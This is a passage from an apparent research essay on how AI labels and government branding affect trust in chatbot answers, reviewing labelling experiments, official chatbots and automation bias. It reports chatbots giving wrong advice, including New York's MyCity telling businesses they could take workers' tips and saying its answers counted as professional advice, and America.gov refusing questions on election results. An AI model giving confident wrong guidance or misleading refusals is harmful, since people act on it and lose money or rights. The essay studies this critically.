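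Some of the distrust may come from what people think the label means. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, participants doubted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed AI had done all the work. Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider compared different AI labels for news in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

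An institution's name could raise trust through the same assumption, if readers think it means staff have checked the answer. Reis and colleagues' results count against this, because the researchers told people that a doctor had revised the text. But people may be more willing to believe that an organisation they know has checked an answer than that an unnamed doctor has.

### The label and the text behind it

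Most experiments keep the text fixed and change the label, so they can't compare the effect of the label with the effect of who wrote the text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both. They took 75 health questions with answers by qualified professionals and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers, all from professionals or all from GPT-4. The researchers labelled three of the six as coming from human professionals and three as coming from AI. Participants rated their trust in each answer on 13 items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

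| Who wrote the text | Labelled as human professionals | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

People trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals' (3.97 compared with 3.89 overall), but they trusted text labeled as AI less than text labeled as human (3.82 compared with 4.04). So the same person might prefer an AI's writing but rate it lower after learning that an AI wrote it. AI text labeled as a human professional's earned the most trust. An institution that publishes AI answers without making the AI's role clear would be presenting them in a similar way.

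These results support the sceptics' claim about the AI label but not their claim about content. The label's effect was almost three times that of the text. The researchers had kept only the GPT-4 answers that matched the professionals' in topic, length and format, so participants had few differences in content to react to. The participants were also young, with almost two-thirds aged 18 to 24, and reported a good understanding of AI.

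In a further laboratory study with 40 people, Sun and colleagues found that eye movements varied with the label as well as the text. People may therefore read a text differently, as well as rate it differently, depending on its stated source. Some survey participants described this themselves, including one who said that an AI label made them read more critically. Another said that the label made no difference to how they treated the information.

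### Persuasion without a penalty

An answer can change people's minds even if they think poorly of its source. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

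The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label reduced this shift by an estimated 1.04 points compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase). The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points. The labels had no detectable effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. Only older participants responded noticeably less well to the AI label than to the human one.

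This experiment is probably the best evidence that content outweighs the stated author, because even the largest plausible effect of the label was less than a third of the effect of reading the message. But the researchers chose policies on which few people hold strong views, corrected the factual errors in the messages, and described both the AI and the human as experts. They also removed institutional affiliations and other credibility cues, and warn that their findings apply mainly to messages without such attribution. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a government department's name above the text would have.

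In a British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. Half saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label did lower the article's perceived accuracy, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and it slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy, which fits Gallegos and colleagues' results.

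The two experiments' results differ on perceived accuracy, and familiarity with AI may help explain why. Gallegos and colleagues recruited from Prolific, a paid research site whose members know AI-written text relatively well. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of British addresses in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI. They gave half their participants a short explanation of the technology before the article, and the accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller in that group. If unfamiliarity causes much of the penalty, the penalty should shrink as people get used to chatbots, and institutions could then rely on it less as a check on overconfidence.

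Other research also finds that stated authorship affects some outcomes more than others. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally effective at influencing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's stated intentions. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* covers studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this.

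Pictures seem to be different. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the event, whereas readers can weigh an argument whoever wrote it. A tax answer falls somewhere in between, because it offers some reasoning but most readers can't check the rule it relies on.

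### How a penalty and a premium can coexist

The studies by Landrum, Reis, Sun and their colleagues all compared a human source with an AI one, which measures distrust of AI. Only a comparison of the same text in a branded and an unbranded chatbot measures trust inflation. A person could trust an official's letter more than an official chatbot, and still trust the official chatbot more than an unbranded one.

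Suppose readers rate an answer 3.5 out of 5 when they know nothing about its origin, an AI label lowers the rating by 0.4, and a government logo raises it by 0.3. A government official's answer would then score 3.8, the government chatbot's 3.4 and an unbranded chatbot's 3.1. An experiment comparing only the official with the government chatbot would show the 0.4 penalty for AI but not the effect of the logo, which adds 0.3 to both scores.

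The same problem affects several other studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people preferred vaccine messages labelled as coming from human authorities, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to messages labelled as coming from AI. That preference could reflect distrust of AI, trust in the agency, or both.

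A German experiment on influenza vaccination tested the effects of an institution's name and an AI label separately. Researchers showed 1,029 adults the same argument for vaccination under one of four labels, which attributed it to ChatGPT, Germany's official Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO), STIKO working with ChatGPT, or nobody. Participants rated the argument most correct when it was attributed to STIKO and least correct when it was attributed to ChatGPT, with the unlabelled version in between. Average ratings of the argument's strength followed the same order, but only ChatGPT's score differed reliably from the unlabelled version's.

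Trust in STIKO widened the gap between the STIKO and ChatGPT labels, as trust transfer predicts, but trust in AI did not narrow it. About half the participants had never used a tool such as ChatGPT, so their general attitude to AI may have had little effect on how they judged this text.

The joint label comes close to the comparison needed to test for trust inflation, because it adds a real institution's name to ChatGPT's. On average, participants rated the joint version no better than ChatGPT alone and clearly worse than STIKO alone (by 0.25 points for strength and 0.43 for correctness, on five-point scales). This supports the sceptics, as does Reis and colleagues' similar finding about doctors.

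However, the null result is not very precise. The published differences imply that the argument was rated about 0.15 points stronger under the joint label than under ChatGPT's. If the margins of error are like those for the other comparisons, the true boost could be anything from nothing to more than a third of a point. Among people who trusted STIKO highly, the joint label did make the argument seem stronger than ChatGPT's label, though the similar difference in correctness ratings fell just short of statistical significance. An institution's name may therefore improve ratings of AI text mainly among people who already trust the institution, who are also the people most likely to use its chatbot.

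Experts had in fact written the argument, and the label named STIKO as a co-author. People might respond differently to a chatbot with STIKO's logo at the top, because they would assume less human involvement or because the logo would be more prominent.

In Merle and colleagues' news experiment, the AI label changed how credible people thought the message was but not how credible they thought the outlet was. They considered a news agency more credible than a blog whatever the label. If this carries over to official chatbots, an AI label would make users more doubtful about an answer without weakening their confidence in the agency behind it.

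### Why an AI penalty doesn't cancel out a logo

Readers would be no better at telling which answers are wrong even if the two effects roughly offset each other and an official chatbot with a clear AI label ended up with about the right amount of trust on average. Reis and colleagues, Landrum and colleagues, and the German researchers used sound information throughout, so the distrust they measured was distrust of good advice.

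An AI label could make people worse at telling correct information from misinformation. The Debrief reports an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible, which the researchers call a "truth-falsity crossover effect". This is a single, surprising result that needs replication, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI label makes people more careful about false information.

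### From a job title to a logo

"AI nurse" is an invented title for a system that nobody had used, so participants had no history with it to base trust on. The title also named no organisation that would be accountable for mistakes. A real hospital's name would supply both history and accountability, so its effect could be much larger than the title's.

ChatGPT was also an awkward comparison because it is one of the best-known brands in AI. The AI nurse's title may have raised trust while ChatGPT's fame raised it by a similar amount, which would produce the same null result. Landrum and colleagues could have tested the title on its own by comparing the AI nurse with a chatbot that had neither a title nor a famous name.

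Descriptions of an AI can affect trust in other circumstances. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which statements about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much people trusted it, even though the underlying information stayed the same. Labeling accurate AI answers as a doctor's has also made them seem more trustworthy.

Evidence from real institutions is mixed but leans against the sceptics. People preferred a Canada.ca chatbot to Google's, and they trusted a German university's chatbot half a point more than ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues repeated the second comparison among the 68 people who had never switched away from the default GPT-4o model, and they still trusted the university's chatbot more. A better choice of models therefore can't explain the gap, though the university's privacy protections might.

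Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly name the source, and Reis and colleagues did the same in their second experiment, so everyone in these results had noticed the label. Users of an official app, however, may miss a small AI notice, and the institution's name could then influence them without the distrust that the label produced in the experiments.

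## The view that official answers deserve more trust, and how official chatbots have performed

The Canadians who trusted a Canada.ca chatbot more than Google's were mistaken only if the official chatbot was no more reliable. Some people think official chatbots usually are more reliable, because a government can limit a chatbot to its own guidance, test it before release, and take responsibility when it gets something wrong. If a government does all this, its name is good evidence that the answers are reliable, and the extra trust is justified.

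Limiting the sources should keep out errors from outdated, foreign or unofficial web pages. Testing shows how often the answers are wrong, and lets the institution hold back a chatbot that isn't good enough. Taking responsibility for the answers gives the institution a reason to be careful. It can also make acting on an answer sensible despite some doubt, because people who will get their money back if the answer is wrong have less to lose. The argument therefore depends on whether institutions do these things, and government chatbots have had very mixed results.

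### GOV.UK Chat in testing and in use

In March 2026, GDS published the results of two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and to better language models.

GDS's standard is fairly strict, because assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, so an incomplete answer can fail. GDS does not say how many of the failures were incomplete and how many were false. But an incomplete answer can still be costly, as when a chatbot told a pensioner to keep a heating payment before asking about other income.

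A chatbot can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions, so the answer rate matters too. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, now that GDS has programmed it to ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. A refusal is usually less harmful than an error, because it prompts people to look elsewhere.

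GDS says that the chatbot outscores consumer assistants on government questions, but it doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has tested general models, but not GOV.UK Chat, on this kind of question. Its benchmark, introduced in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), contains 22,066 questions with answers based on GOV.UK pages. The models were generally accurate, but all of them were inconsistent and some answers were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B answered that a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

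The institute found that general models don't reliably put official information first unless someone configures them to, as GDS has done. This makes GDS's claim plausible. However, those two models are small, developers have since released much stronger ones, and a consumer assistant that searches the web can also read GOV.UK. Any lead the official chatbot has may therefore shrink.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in the released version. LITRG thought the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it asked far fewer questions than GDS had. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but not that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It also left out new digital reporting rules for landlords with more than £50,000 of income, although it described them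 in detail when Which? asked about them directly.

Public Sector Network relays another example from The Times, in which someone on £99,000 asked how an extra £1,000 of income would affect their tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. But parents lose eligibility once their expected adjusted net income goes over £100,000, so a few pounds of savings interest could make this person ineligible. Tax is among the subjects that people ask the chatbot about most, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Weak tax answers would therefore affect many users, who can't tell from the logo that a tax answer is less reliable than one about a driving licence.

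GDS made the chatbot available to everyone with the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported that it was performing as well as in the latest pilot. According to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, the app had 563,000 registered users that month, though they have to opt in to use the chatbot. In August, GDS still described it as experimental. It was not yet available on the GOV.UK website, where GDS planned to start testing it later in the year.

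After release, automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems in the answers for staff to review, according to GDS's account of the engineering. This does not protect the person who receives a wrong answer, but it gives GDS a chance to fix the problem for later users.

### Canada's AI Answers

The Canada.ca Experience Office has tested a similar service, AI Answers, in three trials. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer questions using information from Canadian government websites. It downloads the relevant pages when someone asks a question, instead of relying on a stored copy, because government pages change often. Staff from the departments concerned helped evaluate the answers.

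| Trial | Questions | Accurate answers | Positive feedback from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | 1,763 | 94% | 88% |
| October to November 2025 | 2,866 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 3,222 | 96.7% | 65% |

These accuracy figures are higher than GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but the two governments measure accuracy differently. The Canadian figure is the share of answers without errors. Evaluators separately count "golden" answers, which are fully correct and useful, and these made up 80.5% of answers in the second trial. GDS also fails incomplete answers, so its method might have given the Canadian service a score between 80.5% and 95%.

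Users became less positive as the answers became more accurate. The third trial covered more complex topics, which may explain part of the drop. Anyone who judged the service by user feedback would have concluded that it was getting worse.

The evaluations also led departments to find mistakes in their own web pages. Employment and Social Development Canada found outdated instructions for submitting forms and a gap in its guidance on records of employment. Several teams then started improving their pages. This may be the best reason to expect more from an official chatbot, because a government can correct the source as well as the software, while a company that runs a general chatbot can't rewrite unclear government guidance.

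In early 2026, the office was working towards a wider release that year. It presents the answers as information, not official advice, so it does not take full responsibility for them. GDS and the Canadian office also set their own accuracy standards and chose which results to publish. Their figures are useful evidence that careful testing can produce a fairly reliable chatbot, but independent tests on the same questions would be more convincing.

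### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City also built its chatbot on official pages, but the results were much worse. Mayor Eric Adams launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

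In March 2024, The Markup and another news organisation, THE CITY, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. When the reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, it said they did not. With some exceptions, the city has banned discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income, including rental assistance, since 2008. Quartz found this rule on the city's website. Like GOV.UK Chat's answer about the gift to a sister, the chatbot's answer contradicted guidance the government had already published.

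The chatbot also told businesses that they could take workers' tips, which is illegal, and that they could refuse cash, which a city law has prohibited since 2020. Businesses that followed this advice could have faced penalties, but much of the harm would have fallen on workers, tenants and customers who had never used the chatbot. For example, a tenant whom a landlord turned away because of a housing voucher would not have seen the chatbot's warning or source links.

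City officials had been confident in the tool. At a panel earlier that month, Kevin Kim, the commissioner responsible for small businesses, said that it "not only has garnered trust" but also spared people from waiting on hold. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped to build it, said the question in his talks with Kim's office was "How do we get to yes?" Neither remark shows that the tool was accurate. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, later criticised the city for releasing unproven software without oversight, according to the university's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

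Adams acknowledged that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" (quoted in Brooklyn Eagle, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024), but kept it on the city's website while staff worked on it. The city strengthened the warnings and told people not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take.

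The city kept the chatbot online until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, looked for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. In early 2026, Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report.

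The city did eventually answer politically for the errors, but only after reporting by journalists, an election and a budget shortfall. Until then, it kept its name on a tool it knew was unreliable. People who trusted the chatbot because they assumed the city would take a faulty service offline were mistaken.

### America.gov and political questions

People can usually tell whether an official chatbot is right about tips or passports by checking its answer against the official guidance. Political questions are harder, because the government running the chatbot may have an interest in the answer. This became a practical problem on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump launched America.gov.

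The America.gov chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. For now, the chatbot only answers questions and links to official pages. The government plans to let people apply for services such as Medicare and passports through the site in 2027.

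On the America.gov chatbot's first day, the Associated Press asked it about several of Trump's well-known claims. It answered that official sources did not show enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 election, and that humans had largely caused recent global warming. But while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

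At about 9:15 the next morning, the chatbot refused to tell an Axios reporter who had won the 2020 election, but it told the reporter's colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By the time Axios published its article that afternoon, the reporter was getting answers like those from the launch (Lotz, 2026, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*).

Reports also conflict on how the chatbot answered questions about inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) says that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found the chatbot would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. On the same day, according to a report carried by The Straits Times, the chatbot told the news agency AFP that official data did not support the claim of "worst inflation ever".

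Dale concluded that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot, which would explain why the refusals started so soon after its answers drew attention. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. But the experts Lotz consulted suggested other causes. A question about an election may be close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions, so whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

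Chance or a difference between the models could explain why two people got different answers on the same morning. Neither explains the timing of the first refusals very well, though reporters asked too few questions to rule out coincidence. The administration could also have changed the instructions and later reversed or adjusted them. A deliberate change is plausible but unproven, and GSA did not immediately respond to Lotz's request for information about the chatbot's restrictions.

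The chatbot's first-day answers contradicted the president because they were based on federal records. This partly supports the case for official chatbots, since it suggests that limiting a system to official sources can make it accurate even when its operator would prefer a different answer. But an operator can remove that protection by changing the system's instructions, without altering the records.

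Refusals can also mislead people without stating anything false. Someone who asks a government website who won an election and gets a refusal may conclude that the result is in dispute. An accuracy score like GDS's would not reveal this problem, because it covers only the answers a chatbot gives. A published list of subjects the chatbot won't discuss, with a record of changes, would help people distinguish a general rule against political commentary from a decision to avoid particular facts.

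A government has a motive to shape its chatbot's answers about subjects such as its leader's record, so an official name is weaker evidence of honesty there than on tax. People have less reason to trust the chatbot on those questions, however well it explains how to renew a passport.

### Whether people are entitled to rely on a chatbot

If an organisation has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, people have a reason to rely on the chatbot's answers that doesn't depend on their accuracy. Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether an airline had to pay for such a mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that customers could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's staff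 later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow customers to apply after travelling.

The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which gave the correct policy. The law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt had not opened the link. According to Law360, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

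The most important part of the decision for branded AI answers concerns the link Moffatt didn't open. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. On this view, a person may treat everything under the organisation's name as coming from the organisation. Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars and received about 650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

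The decision has limited legal weight because it came from a small claims tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its contract but did not supply them, so the tribunal found that defence unproven. Legal scholars discussed these limits in an email exchange that included Low (2024), in which Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial. An organisation with clear terms and prominent warnings might do better in a similar case.

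Kim, the New York commissioner, brought up the Air Canada case at the panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said, explaining that a government must not lose people's trust even once. The Markup published its findings about his chatbot later that month.

A British taxpayer who relies on GOV.UK Chat is in a weaker position than Moffatt was. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may also face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its wrong advice only if it was reasonable to rely on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the person did, and whether they would be left worse off.

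Because the app includes repeated reminders to check its answers, Which? thinks an AI error is unlikely to get a fine or penalty overturned. Someone who gave a house to their sister because of the chatbot's answer would probably still have to pay tax on the gain. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the answers. A screenshot would at least provide a record of the answer, since asking the same question again may not reproduce it.

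The government's publicity encourages more reliance than this. Its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "instant, clear and reliable answers" that remove the need to call helplines. A person who takes this literally may rely on an answer that the government does not guarantee instead of calling an official. The government has good reason to be cautious about liability, since a chatbot that answers thousands of questions could make it responsible for many mistakes. But if it limits its liability, its name gives people little financial protection, and trust in the answers has to rest on their accuracy.

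### What makes an official name informative

People can't tell from a logo alone whether an institution has tested its chatbot, and testing separates good official chatbots from bad ones. MyCity and AI Answers both appeared under a government's name and drew on official pages, but they differed in quality, so limiting a chatbot's sources is not enough to make it good.

An official name becomes informative when institutions refuse to put it on unreliable tools. Suppose half of all official chatbots get 95% of answers right and the other half get 65% right. Someone who sees only a government logo should be about 80% confident in an answer. If governments released only the better half, the logo would justify 95% confidence. GDS did roughly this when it judged its early version not accurate enough for a government site and worked on it for another two years. New York did the opposite when it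 left its chatbot online after learning that the advice was illegal. People who know about that chatbot also have reason to doubt those of other governments.

Publishing test results would help people judge a chatbot by more than its name, provided the results are broken down by subject. An overall score of 90% is little use to someone with a tax question if the chatbot does much worse on tax. Outside organisations should be able to repeat the tests, and agencies need to rerun them after changing the model or its instructions, because a good score from March may not apply to the chatbot people are using in September.

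Governments could also accept more of the cost of mistakes. For example, HMRC could agree to waive penalties for people who followed a GOV.UK Chat answer in good faith, while still collecting the tax they owed. People would have a better reason to rely on the official chatbot than on one without that protection, and the government would have a financial reason to find and correct answers like the one about the sister.

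## Does a trusted name raise belief in wrong answers?

Even a well-tested official chatbot gets some answers wrong, and the harm depends on how many people believe those answers. The three views of branding differ most on whether a trusted name increases that number. Defenders of official chatbots can tolerate some extra belief in wrong answers if people also believe many more right ones.

### Accepting more answers and telling right from wrong

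A trusted name can make people more likely to believe any answer, right or wrong. It can also change discrimination, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who accepts 80% of right answers discriminates well if they accept only 30% of wrong ones, but not at all if they accept 80% of those too.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Readers accept 70% of the answers when they carry no institution's name and 85% when they carry a government logo, and the increase is the same for right and wrong answers. The logo leads readers to accept 135 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. It is harmful overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. If the chatbot gets only 760 answers right, that threshold falls to about 3.2 times.

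| Chatbot's accuracy | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Cost of a wrong acceptance, relative to the gain from a right one, above which the logo does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 15 | 9 times |
| 76% | 114 | 36 | about 3.2 times |

The size of the rise in belief, 15 points here, doesn't affect the last column. If the rise is the same for every answer, the threshold is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A more impressive logo would make the total gain or loss larger, but it couldn't turn a gain into a loss. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during testing, so by this calculation GDS made its crown logo much safer without changing how people respond to it.

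A wrong answer can easily do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who accepts the false answer about giving a house to their sister could face a large, unexpected tax bill, while someone who accepts the right one may save only an accountant's fee. Mistakes about office opening hours do far less harm. The same logo could therefore help users on one subject and harm them on another, even if the chatbot were equally accurate on both.

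A smaller overall rise in acceptance can be worse if acceptance rises more for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose the logo raised acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 30. If 90% of 1,000 answers were right, readers would accept 75 more answers, half the increase in the previous example, but 30 of those would be wrong. The logo would do net harm if accepting a wrong answer did more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

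To separate these effects, researchers must measure belief in right and wrong answers separately. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) does this for briefings about misinformation. On a seven-point scale, people found true claims equally believable whether or not they had read a briefing (about 5.1), but they found false claims less believable after the full briefing (2.80, compared with 3.03 without one). The full briefing therefore helped people tell true claims from false ones. A name that made people careless would have roughly the opposite effect, making wrong answers more believable and harder to tell from right ones.

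Few studies of AI advice measure both how well people distinguish right from wrong answers and how inclined they are to accept answers in general. Of the 18 that Blanchard and colleagues list, only one, by Pak and colleagues, is described as measuring both. It varied the chatbot's politeness, not its name.

Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated a chatbot's correct answers as only 0.16 standard deviations more accurate than its incorrect ones. If people can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones by their content, a trusted name is likely to affect mainly how many answers they accept, since it may not make them much worse at telling the two apart.

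### A doctor's label on GPT-3's answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested the effect of a professional label on answers of differing accuracy. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four doctors sorted GPT-3's answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). An earlier version of the paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, details the results of three experiments.

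In the first experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance.

In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them, and they were willing to believe even the low-accuracy ones. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, GPT-3's low-accuracy answers scored 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85, a difference that could be due to chance. The high-accuracy answers scored 4.26, not reliably more than the low-accuracy ones. Participants also called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors'.

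The third experiment tested labels. At the start, each of 100 people read one of three labels for all the answers: a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had no connection with who had written the answers.

| Actual source of the answer | Trust when labelled "Doctor" | Trust when labelled "AI" | Trust when labelled "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
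| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

Labelling GPT-3's answers as a doctor's rather than an AI's raised trust in the accurate answers by 0.45 points and in the inaccurate ones by 0.16 points. The second increase is too small to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size. People were also no more willing to follow inaccurate advice when they thought it came from a doctor (3.69 under both labels). At face value, the doctor's label helped people tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, since the gap in trust between them grew from 0.17 to 0.46 points.

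That conclusion would be premature. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each of them rated three or so inaccurate AI answers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 0.16-point rise has a margin of error of about a third of a point in either direction. The label could therefore have raised trust in inaccurate answers as much as in accurate ones without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also don't report a test of whether the two effects differed, which is needed to show whether the label changed how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

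The "low accuracy" group could also include answers that weren't wrong. An answer fell into that group if three doctors marked it "maybe", which covered advice that is debatable or depends on the patient's situation, even if the fourth marked it fully accurate. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Other doctors who didn't know this gave the same answers an average accuracy score of 8.1 out of 9, compared with 7.0 from those who knew. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been good, in which case participants were right to trust them.

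The label "Doctor assisted by AI" is closer to a branded chatbot than "Doctor" is, and it gave no clear advantage over "AI", as in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. However, the third experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) included one, and people rated the quality of the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher with an "Expert" label than with no label. A professional label can evidently improve ratings of AI text when it hides the AI's role, but people who rate advice more highly may not also believe it when it is wrong.

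### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

Research on automation bias records what people do with a machine's advice, not just their ratings. The term comes from studies of aviation, and researchers distinguish two kinds of error, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a pilot overlooks a failing engine because no alarm sounded.

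In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Someone sorting out a relative's estate or a late tax return also has a lot to think about.

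The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

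| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, so the figures overstate how far wrong advice leaves people below their unaided level. A separate study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, compared decisions made with AI advice to unaided ones. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, and incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were on their own.

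The system in the mammogram experiment had no famous institution behind it and had built its credibility only through ten good suggestions, yet even very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital's name might give a system the same credibility without that track record. It might also add very little, because people who already follow an unnamed system this often have less room to trust it more.

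### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from trusting wrong AI answers. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes. They had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

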